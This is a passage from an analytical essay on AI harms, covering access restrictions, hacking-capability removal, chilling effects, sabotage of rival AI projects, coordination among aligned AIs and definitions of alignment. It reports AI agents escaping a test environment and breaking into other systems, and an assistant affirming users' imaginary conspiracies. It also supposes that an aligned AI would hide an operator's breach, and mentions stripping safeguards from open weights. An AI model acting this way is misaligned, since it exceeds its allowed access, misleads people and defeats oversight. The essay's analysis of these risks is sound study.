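Giving fewer people access to such a model reduces the danger of misuse by individuals. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 100,000 would use it to attack a hospital. Among a million users there would be about ten attackers. If 300 organisations each gave the model to ten employees, the chance of even one attacker among the 3,000 would be about 3 per cent. Spies would try hardest to join exactly those organisations, which would offset some of the reduction.

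If anything, the republican complaint gets stronger, because a company now decides, partly in consultation with the US government, who may have the full version, and it can withdraw the model from everyone else. Anthropic at one point suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apologised to its customers and later restored access.

The safeguards have other drawbacks. Anthropic set them to be cautious, so they catch some harmless requests, and at launch most questions about biology and chemistry went to the weaker model. To detect attacks, it also began keeping records of all use of these models for 30 days, including by business customers. That is far milder than the wiretaps and informers that Russell Ayres predicted for plutonium. Still, people who have done nothing wrong now put up with a little more monitoring because of what the model could do for somebody else, as the weak version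 of Winner's claim would lead us to expect.

### Taking the hacking out

Anthropic runs its classifiers on computers it controls. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control, so it has to change the model itself. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the initial training text and later training exercises, while trying to preserve the model's general programming skills.

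On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version without these measures and 33 per cent for its predecessor (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The measures therefore removed 9.5 points of a 57.5-point rise, or about a sixth. The model fails twice as often as it would have without them, which might frustrate an amateur, but a patient attacker can try again.

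The result suggests that leaving out the obvious material doesn't separate the dangerous skill from the useful ones very well. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as writing the program, so a model that learns to code will also learn a good deal of hacking. A more thorough method might do better. This isn't strictly a fixed-capability test, because Moonshot was trying to reduce the capability.

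Moonshot says it tries not to publish weights that would raise the absolute limit of cyber capability, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). A release well below that limit could still do harm on the comparative account. The strongest hacking models are restricted, and most people can't use them, so the release could give a great many people an ability they didn't have.

### How long a restriction lasts

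Forkast, writing about the earlier Kimi K3, notes that once a model's weights are public, people can strip out its safeguards and run it offline. They can also train it further, so someone with a collection of hacking exercises could presumably restore some of what Moonshot took out, probably at far less cost than training a model from scratch.

Developers can also copy a closed model's abilities through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to improve Kimi K3. Anthropic designed one of Fable's classifiers to detect distillation, partly because it feared that others would release the copied abilities without safeguards. If Kratsios is right, blocking hackers' requests wasn't enough to keep others from copying Fable's general abilities.

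So restrictions probably delay wider access to a capability. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute has estimated that open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, and it warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". On that estimate, a capability that first appeared in April 2026 would reach open models between August and November. The gap may be wider for hacking, since Kimi K3 was still well behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws.

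A few months can help a lot if people use them well. Anthropic says its restricted models have helped defenders secure critical software. A hospital that repairs a flaw is safe from attacks that exploit it, whoever later gets the model, so the harm goes away even though the capability has spread. But hospitals have to install the repair, and many are slow to do so. Repair also works better for software than for other targets, since no update can make people immune to a new virus overnight.

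### Which harms the test has sorted

The loss of learning in the Turkish classes is the clearest case of a harm that disappears while the capability stays. The bomb's rigid centralisation also seems optional, given what the British and American navies do with the same missile. The capability alone is not to blame in either case.

Good safeguards can prevent most hacking that members of the public would do with the model, as long as its weights stay on the developer's computers. Once the weights of a similar model are public, safeguards can't do much, and the targets have to protect themselves.

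None of the arrangements described here removes concentrated power. A president, a submarine's crew or a company's approved customers can still do what everyone else is prevented from doing. The remaining remedy is the republican one, which is to put that power under public control. Several countries control their armies this way tolerably well, but nobody has had to control an AI that could replace the army.

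No one has tested whether the slower harms can be removed while the capability stays. In the invented example, a tax would keep the ten firms from replacing their staff, but no economy yet has AI that can do nearly every job. Friederich's prediction of eventual abuse concerns decades or centuries. The nearest thing to an experiment may come when countries adopt the same AI systems under different tax and labour laws. Those countries will also differ in wealth, schooling and trade union strength, so they will be hard to compare.

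## Does a capability do harm when nobody uses it?

In the example of the assistant that can enter any computer, a hospital hears what the assistant can do and takes its records offline, and a patient waits longer for an operation even though nobody has broken into anything. Something very similar happened on a large scale in October 2026, when website owners around the world shut down services for fear of an attack. Cases like this are the best evidence that a capability can harm people without anyone using it. But in most of these cases somebody was also using the capability, and there were usually other causes too.

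### Closing a website for fear of a break-in

About 70 per cent of websites run on the programming language PHP. On 21 October its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that let an attacker take control of a server. According to Greig (2026) in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, an outside audit had pointed to one of them in 2024, but nobody knew how to exploit it at the time, and PHP's small security team couldn't settle on a fix that wouldn't break other software. Earlier in 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif used AI to help turn the old bugs into working attacks, according to Whittaker (2026) in *PHP had a rough week for security*.

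Word leaked before the fixes were out, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to strike before the repairs were made. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that limited access to their sites, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026). Banks in Japan and hundreds of other sites went offline.

Were they reacting to attacks or to the possibility of attacks? On the day of the release, *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) reported that attackers were already exploiting the flaws. By the next day there had been millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen one succeed (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). A week later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that attackers had compromised 24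 firewalls and entered a network linked to the US government. Whittaker concluded at the end of the month that website owners had largely averted a wave of mass hacking.

So the closures were partly a response to use. But a customer who couldn't reach a Japanese bank that day lost something because of what other people might do, even though, as far as officials knew, nobody had got into the bank.

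It is harder to say how much of this was due to AI. Once a fix is public, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, and they did so long before AI could help. In April 2014, Canada's tax agency closed its online services because of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, and still lost the social insurance numbers of about 900 people. AI probably led more owners to close their sites in 2026 because they thought they had less time, but nobody has measured how many more.

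Working attacks existed for months before October, but the mass closures began only when news of them spread. A convincing hoax would probably have closed many of the same sites, at least for a few hours.

Irei asks whether the response was an overreaction. The small number of known break-ins doesn't settle that, since the closures and quick repairs may be why there were so few.

### Reading Wikipedia after Snowden

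In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents showed that the agency was collecting phone records and internet communications on a huge scale. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney studied whether people then avoided reading about topics that might look suspicious.

Penney took 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched a list of terrorism keywords from the Department of Homeland Security, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". They had 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. The method, called an interrupted time series, fits one straight line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after:

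views = a + b × (month) + c × (1 from June 2013, otherwise 0) + d × (months since June 2013)

Here *b* is the trend before the disclosures, *c* is the jump or drop when they appeared, and *d* is the change in the trend afterwards. If people were censoring themselves, *c* should be negative, and if the effect grew over time, *d* should also be negative.

The drop came to 995,085 views a month, over 30 per cent of the total for May. But views of the article on Hamas had surged in two of the months because of wars in Gaza. Without that article, the drop was 693,617 views, or just under 25 per cent, and views went from rising by about 41,000 a month to falling by about 26,000 a month. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by about 15 per cent in June 2013, so roughly 10 percentage points of the drop could be due to the disclosures. An earlier study by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker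 had found a 5 per cent fall in Google searches for sensitive terms. Sören Preibusch, who studied Bing searches and the use of privacy software, found that people's behaviour changed at first but soon went back to normal.

The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praised Penney's care but pointed out that the figures covered only desktop computers, while readers were moving to phones. That shift could explain a downward trend but is unlikely to explain a sudden drop.

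The study faced a more serious challenge when the Wikimedia Foundation used it as evidence in a lawsuit against the NSA. The Justice Department hired the statistician Alan Salzberg, who found in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019) that 35 of the 48 articles had peaked before May 2013 and only two peaked in that month. Without the Hamas article, total views were highest in April, when two brothers bombed the Boston Marathon. When Salzberg moved the break in the model a month earlier, the model showed a reversal there too. Typical views between 2015 and 2018 were often higher than in June 2013, which counts against a permanent effect.

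(One of Salzberg's other objections is weaker. He complains that only half of the months fall inside the model's 95 per cent confidence band. But a confidence band around a trend line shows how uncertain the line is, and many individual months can lie outside it.)

*Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (Penney, 2019) answered that Salzberg had picked articles such as "Pakistan" and "Iran", which hardly anybody is nervous about reading. In a survey of 415 internet users, the most sensitive topics were improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate. Views of all four articles rose until June and then fell sharply. This is a good reply, but people also read about these subjects after a bombing. Two days after the Boston attack, a fertiliser plant in Texas that stored ammonium nitrate exploded, and the ammonium nitrate article had 138,363 views in April, against an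 average of about 49,000 in March and May. Penney replaced the April figure with that average and still found a drop.

Some people likely censored themselves in the summer of 2013, but the 25 per cent figure is probably too high, and the effect may not have lasted.

The NSA was using its systems every day, so this isn't a case of an unused capability. But it had been running PRISM, one of the main programmes Snowden revealed, since 2007. If readers avoided certain articles in June 2013, it was because they had read the news, and nothing else had changed for nearly all of them.

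American courts have been reluctant to call this an injury. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the army's domestic intelligence work because it considered a chilling effect from the "mere existence" of a surveillance programme too speculative. *The Surveillance State’s First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical* (Eddington, 2026) argues that there is now evidence of such effects. In any case, the court was deciding who may sue, and someone too frightened to look up a subject has lost something even if they can't bring a case.

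### Calling a true report fake

AI can fabricate video and audio of real people, so a politician caught on camera can claim that a genuine recording is a deepfake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of such a lie the "liar's dividend". The politician doesn't have to use AI, because voters only need to have heard what it can do.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments, with 15,287 American adults, that tested whether politicians benefit from falsely claiming that a true report is fake. Of the participants, 11,820 read about a scandal and 3,467 watched one on video. The scandals were real and involved embarrassing remarks by four politicians, two from each party. In four of the experiments, the politician either said nothing or claimed that the report was fake. One version of the claim stressed that it is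 hard to know what is true these days, and the other blamed political opponents.

| The politician's claim | Effect on support after a written report | Effect on support after a video |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell what is true | +0.17 standard deviations | No clear effect in either experiment |
| My opponents are behind this | +0.21 standard deviations | No clear effect in February 2021, +0.14 in November 2022 |

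In the first experiment, about 44 per cent of people who read a report with no reply said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who also read one of the false claims. The false claims made even supporters of the other party somewhat less hostile.

But the results are weak evidence that the existence of deepfakes does the damage. People could always invent a written story, so AI isn't needed to explain why the lie works on text. AI should matter most for video, where the lie failed in three of four tests. In the remaining experiment, with 2,996 people, Schiff and colleagues compared the "nobody can tell" claim with an apology and with a flat denial that didn't mention misinformation. The claim beat the apology by 0.10 standard deviations but the denial by only 0.06, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.167). Much of the benefit may therefore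 come from denying the story.

A better test would compare voters who know about deepfakes with similar voters who don't. Awareness of deepfakes may have had an effect here, since the share of people who had never heard of them fell from 22 per cent to 8 per cent between the two video experiments, and one of the claims began to work. But the second experiment also took place just after an election, when people may have been more partisan, and recruited participants from a different website. Fake video has become much more convincing since 2022, so a genuine recording may now be easier to dismiss. However, in another experiment by Schiff and colleagues, fact-checking could wipe out the politician's gain from the lie.

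They also mention a case from Gabon, where people alleged that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake, and the allegation helped bring about a failed coup. If the video was genuine, the harm came from people's belief in the technology, not from its use in the video. But the accusation was plausible because people had seen or read about deepfakes made with AI elsewhere.

### Students who stay away from computing

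Enrolment in computer science at American universities fell in autumn 2026, and press coverage linked the fall to AI.

Some of the students who stayed away may be reacting to what employers already do with AI, since young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen behind. Others may be reacting to what they expect AI to do by the time they graduate. An 18-year-old who starts a degree in 2026 will look for a job in about 2030, so even a well-informed student has to rely on a forecast. Enrolment figures don't show how many students are in each group.

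They also don't show that AI is the main cause. After the dot-com crash, the number of new computer science majors in the United States fell by about half between 2000 and 2005, before students were worried about AI writing code. Technology companies have cut many jobs since 2022, partly because of higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic. Many graduate students in computing come from abroad, and stricter visa rules may have kept some of them away. Researchers could compare universities near employers that still hire beginners with those near employers that have stopped. If enrolment fell equally at both, expectations about AI would be a more likely cause than the local job market.

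It is also unclear whether the students have been harmed. Someone who trains as a nurse instead and has a good career may be glad of the warning. But if the forecast is wrong, that student has given up a job they would have liked because they expected AI to do something it never did.

### Attacking a project before it works

The most dangerous reaction would be military. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states have strong reasons to sabotage a rival's most advanced AI project before it is finished. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI.

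Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider a state that is falling behind in the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task. A rival that gets there first might be able to disarm or dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the AI, and would put everyone in danger if it loses control. The state that is behind therefore can't safely wait. It may be able to stop the project, because training such a system takes large data centres, which are vulnerable to spies, hackers and, as a last resort, missiles. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect each side to hold back because it knows its rivals could do this. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already roughly describes relations between the leading AI powers.

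Perfect intent alignment would remove only half of this motive. The rival wouldn't lose control of its AI, but the state that is behind could be sure the AI would do whatever the rival wanted.

As a rough calculation, an attack on a rival's project looks worthwhile if *s* × *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. Here *p* is the attacker's estimate of the chance that the project will give the rival a decisive advantage, *L* is what the attacker would lose if it did, *s* is the chance that an attack would stop the project, and *C* is what the attacker would lose by attacking, including through retaliation. With *p* at 10 per cent, *s* at 50 per cent and *L* at 100, an attack looks worthwhile if *C* is below 5. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the project would really have worked. In this example, nine out of ten such attacks would be on projects that were never going to give anyone a decisive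 advantage.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that states can't observe each other's progress well enough for deterrence to work. A breakthrough might come from a better algorithm, with no new buildings for a satellite to photograph. A state might also attack because of a false alarm. Defenders of the theory can reply that deterrence has never needed perfect information, but a false alarm could still endanger people who live near a data centre.

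The threat may also not be believable. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a nuclear war, and AI improves in many small steps, none of which seems worth that risk. Mutual assured destruction gave both sides a reason not to strike first, whereas this threat only works if somebody is willing to strike first. A threat of covert sabotage is more believable. Around 2009 and 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges without starting a war.

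Sabotage might only delay a project, or drive it into hiding. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more money and people into a secret nuclear weapons programme. A leading AI power that feared an attack might likewise conceal its work or hurry to finish.

These objections are good reasons to doubt that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace, but weaker reasons to think that nobody would attack. Governments sometimes start wars over weapons they mistakenly believe another country has. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq largely because they thought it had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors later found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The war killed well over a hundred thousand people.

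### A secret capability and a false rumour

The cases vary in whether the capability was real and whether people believed in it, so it is possible to compare the two.

| | People believed in it | Hardly anybody knew |
|---|---|---|
| The capability was real | Websites closed after word of the PHP attacks leaked; some readers probably avoided sensitive articles after June 2013 | Websites stayed open while only researchers and developers knew of the PHP attacks; readers had no reason to change their habits while PRISM was secret |
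| The capability wasn't real | The invasion of Iraq | Nothing to react to |

People reacted when they believed a capability existed, whether or not it did, and didn't react when they hadn't heard of it. "Harmful by existing" is therefore a slightly misleading description of these cases. Existence matters mainly because it is usually why people believe in the capability, and a real capability is harder to hide or disprove than an imaginary one.

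Getting rid of a capability therefore does little to prevent such harm without proof that it is gone. Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons years before the invasion but never convinced its enemies that it had.

A secret capability can still affect people through the one person who knows about it. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, President Truman received a full report of the first atomic test, before the United States had dropped a bomb on anyone. Churchill thought the news had made Truman a changed man, who bossed the whole meeting. Truman could be more stubborn without threatening anybody. The assistant's owner might similarly drive a harder bargain with a neighbour, knowing there was another way to win. But this effect too depends on belief, because an owner who wrongly believed the assistant had the capability would be just as stubborn.

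(Building a secret system also uses money and electricity that other people could have had. So does building a secret swimming pool.)

The domination argument is the only one that might condemn a secret system whose owner behaves as before. On Pettit's account, whether the neighbour knows about the system makes no difference to whether the owner dominates them. Fear isn't enough for domination, since a timid person may fear someone who has no power over them and still be free. Someone falsely rumoured to have such a system therefore doesn't dominate people merely because the rumour frightens them, though it may give that person real power to make threats. By contrast, on Niko Kolodny's rival idea of inferiority, as Pettit describes it, believed power can be enough to make one person another's inferior, but power that neither of them is aware of can't.

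Even Pettit's argument applies only if someone knows what the assistant can do, since an owner who has never found out doesn't dominate anyone. In that case, the neighbour can complain only about the risk that the owner will find out.

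## Would perfectly aligned AIs help people avoid these harms?

When all ten firms replace their staff, each ends up £7 million a year worse off. Anybody who can do the arithmetic can predict this loss, so a perfectly aligned and competent AI certainly could, and it would presumably tell its operator. This suggests what is probably the best objection to the idea that obedient AIs could leave everyone worse off. If people don't want a harm, AIs that serve them will warn them about it, forecast how it is likely to happen and negotiate with each other to prevent it.

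### Why doesn't the AI manager tell the board?

Paul Christiano raised this objection in the online discussion of Andrew Critch's 2021 story, in which competing companies eventually use up the world's oxygen. He kept asking what a single aligned company would do at each step. He asked why its AI manager wouldn't tell the board where things were heading, and why, if food and oxygen were running short, it wouldn't work as hard to secure them as it did to build factories. Christiano accepted that an aligned company would automate completely and compete as hard as the rest, but he argued that its profits would still go to shareholders, who would spend them on what they wanted. He concluded that the companies in the story were misaligned.

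Critch replied that competition would already have led the boards to tell their AI managers to stop checking in, and he called this a failure of bargaining. He therefore wanted more researchers to study how AI systems and institutions can cooperate. Another participant answered that people could leave this research to the first aligned AIs.

They also disagreed about how much a company or country loses by looking after people. Christiano imagined that everybody else reinvests 99 per cent of their income while you reinvest 95 per cent and spend the rest on human needs. He estimated that your share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share reinvested, the fall is nearer a third, since 10,000^(0.95/0.99) is about 6,900.) That is a small loss for keeping people safe and comfortable, but it grows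 with the cost of doing so. If you had to spend half your income on them, you would keep only about 1 per cent of your original share.

In a later online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter pointed out that feeding everybody takes around 1 per cent of the world's GDP, and that the percentage would fall as AI made the economy grow. Another replied that letting people live as comfortably as they do now would take closer to 100 per cent of today's GDP. Both may be right, in which case it would become cheap to keep people alive long before it became cheap to maintain their current standard of living.

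The first commenter's version of the objection relies on self-interest, not generosity. Shareholders, board members and politicians want to keep their power, so they can ask their AIs whether a new way of running the company or the government would leave them powerless, and reject it if so. An opponent imagined a contest between two teams of people and AIs. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible, and the other gives the same instruction but adds that its people must stay in charge. The opponent expected the first team to win. The commenter answered that the second team's AI could pursue power in exactly the same way as the first, then let its people decide how to use it.

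That is a good answer if the AI is perfectly aligned, because the people risk nothing by trusting it. But it leaves them with a weak form of control, since the AI makes all the decisions during the contest.

Christiano's side seems to have the stronger argument about outright extinction, because even the winners of the race would die. Governments have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons, as one participant in the 2021 discussion noted, and only a handful of governments would have to agree. The same participant thought the United States and China probably wouldn't knowingly take enormous risks if they had aligned advisers, but accepted that they might. Critch was more worried, and put the chance of a race between two or more cultures ending in human extinction this century at 10 per cent or more.

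### An agreement among the ten firms

The ten firms' advisers should recommend a binding agreement to keep the staff, which would leave each firm at 0 instead of minus 7. They could write it to take effect only once all ten firms have signed, so that a firm risks nothing by signing.

The tenth signature may still be hard to get. If nine firms go ahead without the tenth, each of them ends at minus 1, while the tenth replaces its staff and ends at plus 2, so every firm would like to be the tenth. The nine can threaten to abandon the agreement, but they would rather have minus 1 than minus 7, so the tenth firm's AI may well advise its operator to hold out.

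Even if all ten firms sign, one that secretly replaces its staff still gains 2 while the others keep theirs. If inspectors had a one in four chance of catching it, the fine would have to be more than 8 to remove the temptation. Because it is perfectly aligned, the AI that recommended the agreement will also try to hide a breach if its operator wants to cheat, and it might do so much better than a human accountant could.

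The firms may not need a court if they can see each other's staffing. If one firm cheats, the other nine can respond by replacing their own staff the following year. The cheating firm then gains 2 for one year and loses 7 every year afterwards, so no competent adviser would recommend cheating. This supports the objection, but only if the others notice in time and are still in business. The threat of retaliation would do little to deter a firm that could bankrupt the others within the year, or a country that could use a secret lead in AI to disarm its rivals.

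The agreement also has to come early enough. Once the firms have replaced their staff, ending the race means finding and training new people, which might cost each firm £35 million. Ending it is still worth £7 million a year to each firm, but recovering the hiring cost takes five years, and a manager who has to show good results next year might refuse. An aligned AI could have warned the firms before they dismissed anyone, but the warning helps only if they act on it, and the loss may look small and distant at the time. Political influence is even harder to recover than staff, because people who have lost it can't simply vote to get it back.

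The staff are not party to the agreement, which protects them only because the firms would lose money by replacing them. If each firm saved £12 million instead of £3 million, each of the ten would come out £2 million ahead, and their AIs would advise them to replace their staff. If each firm's staff then lost £15 million in wages, the staff would lose £150 million in total while the firms gained £20 million, even though every AI had given its operator excellent advice.

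The staff could offer to work for less. But they would then spend less in the town, and if their spending fell in line with their wages, they would have to accept a cut of more than 40 per cent before the firms preferred to keep them. Somebody would also have to negotiate for all ten workforces at once. Aligned AIs of their own would help the staff find the best deal available, but they couldn't give them much to bargain with if the firms no longer needed their work. (Votes are an important exception, for as long as governments respect them.)

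The people who make the objection often accept this. Christiano agreed that the economy may serve managers better than ordinary workers, but distinguished this from Critch's complaint that companies would fail even their shareholders. The commenter who thought people could keep their power meant *some* people, and added that this shouldn't reassure the typical person.

### What people want now and what they would want on reflection

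Critch and Christiano disagreed about whether an AI manager is aligned if its board tells it to stop asking questions and it obeys. Critch said the AI was highly aligned with the board because it was following instructions. Christiano thought that an AI that keeps its operator happy from day to day, while drifting away from what the operator really wants, is a standard example of misalignment.

Part of the disagreement is over what the operator "wants", which could mean what the board intends today or what it would endorse if it understood the consequences and had time to think. The objection depends on something closer to the second meaning, because an AI that serves only the board's current intentions won't warn a board that doesn't want warnings.

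Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Who's in Charge?* that the two can differ with today's AI. They studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. One AI model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the rest. In a test, over 95 per cent of the second model's ratings were within one step of human ratings on a four-step scale.

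The ratings covered three ways a conversation could disempower users. The AI might encourage false beliefs, make moral judgements that users should make for themselves, or take over decisions and actions that should reflect users' own values. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next.

According to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*, only about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and only about 1 in 6,000 had severe potential to distort the user's actions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of conversations about software. About 1 conversation in 5,600 contained signs that someone had acted against their own values.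 Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then came back to say that they regretted it and that "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell well below average when there were signs, often expressions of regret, that users had acted against their values. But when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, the share stayed above average, perhaps because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

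The ratings are weaker evidence than they look. People rated whole conversations, nobody knows how they would have rated a less compliant answer, and the users who gave ratings may not be typical. The study also covers only one company's product, and two of its four authors worked there.

The regretted messages fit the worry about obedient AI best, because the user asked for a message and got one. But in some of the conversations involving false beliefs, Claude told people that imaginary conspiracies against them were real. Someone who asks "am I crazy?" usually wants a true answer, so an AI that flatters them isn't doing what they want even at that moment. The study therefore shows less about perfect alignment than its headline figures might suggest, but it does show that people can approve of help they would later reject.

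Training an AI on people's approval may not stop it from disempowering them. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible answers so that developers can train an assistant to give better ones. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and used the model to select the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers to each. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random.

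An AI could instead try to work out what its user would want on reflection, but it might get this wrong. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI that substitutes its own values for the user's can also disempower the user, even if it means well. It might be safer for the AI to give an unwelcome warning once and then let the user decide. This would still annoy some users, and a board determined to go faster could ignore the warning.

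### The people who want everybody to slow down

In 2026, many people inside AI companies said publicly that AI might be developing too fast to be safe. In June, Anthropic proposed that the leading laboratories agree to slow down or pause for a time, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). At the end of July, Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", whose signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed for a slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they wanted a way to coordinate in future, not an immediate slowdown.

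Game theorists call a situation like the ten firms' a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios used the term in its headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with nearly the same access as employees, so that others could check whether it was keeping its promises. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that it could be verified. Amodei thought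 even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it to improve alignment.

The ten firms' advisers would recognise these problems, and the evaluators are a kind of inspector. Amodei noted that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need the government's support. Competition law generally discourages rivals from agreeing to hold back, an obstacle Critch had mentioned in 2021. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily to follow them. Amodei argued that the size of the danger depends heavily on how developers build AI and how societies govern it.

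Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself. Karpf also distrusted the source of the proposal, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The ten firms were all the same size, but AI companies aren't, and an agreement that keeps them in their current positions benefits whoever is ahead. The proposal may still be right, but rivals have a reason to resist it and outsiders have a reason to ask who negotiated it.

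Companies and politicians also tended to look to each other to go first. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, while Amodei was asking the federal government to act. In December, Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

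This episode is only suggestive, because today's AI systems aren't perfectly aligned. One reason for the alarm was that OpenAI's own agents had escaped from a locked test environment in July and broken into at least two other companies' systems. Perfect alignment would remove that reason for slowing down. Perfectly aligned AIs might also give everybody better advice. Some opponents doubt that the danger is large, and an honest forecast from a trusted AI might change their minds. AIs could also help design inspections that don't expose a company's secrets.

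But the leaders who backed a slowdown were already warning others about the danger, so they didn't need an AI to tell them about it. They still lacked a way to be sure that their rivals would slow down too. It is too early to say that they have failed, because serious agreements often take years, but they may not have that long if AI keeps improving as fast as Amodei fears.

### Which harms good advice would prevent

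The objection works against stories in which everyone with any power loses badly and could have agreed to stop. For example, aligned and competent managers wouldn't let the oxygen run out. The objection also works against a war that starts only because military AI systems are bad at predicting each other, and against many hidden dangers of new technology, since a competent AI would be more likely than people to spot them in advance.

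It also weakens the argument that competition would cause most of the other harms. The ten firms could probably escape from minus 7 if they could monitor each other and started early. Rival states would find this harder, because cheating could give one of them a permanent advantage and no court could punish it. Aligned AIs might also calm some of the fears that lead people to close websites or attack a rival's project. But people would have to trust an AI that works for someone else and would lie if its operator wanted it to.

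Perfectly aligned AIs would do little to prevent misuse, because the operator wants the harm. Their good advice also wouldn't help the staff when the firms profit from replacing them, or free the neighbour from the power of the assistant's owner. The assistant might tell its owner that the neighbour is frightened and suggest giving up the ability to break into the neighbour's computer. If the owner says no, the assistant will drop the matter and the owner will keep that ability.

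## How broadly should alignment be defined?

If the owner refuses to give up power over the neighbour and the assistant drops the subject, the assistant is still perfectly aligned in Christiano's sense, because it is trying to do what its operator wants. Other researchers define alignment more broadly, and under some of their definitions the same assistant is misaligned. The definition makes no difference to the neighbour, but it affects which harms AI companies think they have to prevent and what the public understands when a company says its model is aligned.

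### From one operator to a whole society

Even the narrow definition is less settled than it looks. CeSIA's textbook chapter mostly discusses one AI and one human, but it defines alignment as building machines that faithfully try to do what we want, "or what we ought to want them to do". An assistant that did what its owner *ought* to want might refuse to attack a hospital, so this definition depends partly on moral questions.

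Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind count an AI as misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against the intent of its *developer*. Under this definition, an AI that refuses a user's order to hack is still aligned if the developer has forbidden hacking. Perfect alignment with the developer would therefore prevent a lot of misuse, as long as the developer objects to it.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has proposed the broader standard of impact alignment. An AI meets it if it doesn't take actions that people would judge to be bad, dangerous or catastrophic, whatever it was trying to do. Hubinger argues that an AI will meet the standard if it has the right goals and pursues them competently, even in unfamiliar situations. (Confusingly, he calls having the right goals "intent alignment", although he means goals that are good for people in general and not just for one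 operator.)

In the online discussion of these definitions, one critic brought up an AI researcher who means well but unwittingly builds a dangerous AI. Neither "has the wrong goals" nor "is incompetent" seems quite right as a description of that researcher. Another commenter imagined a robot whose goal is to beat you at chess. A weak robot plays good moves, but a much more capable one with the same goal might work out how to drug your tea. Whether an AI is impact-aligned can therefore depend on its capabilities as well as its goals.

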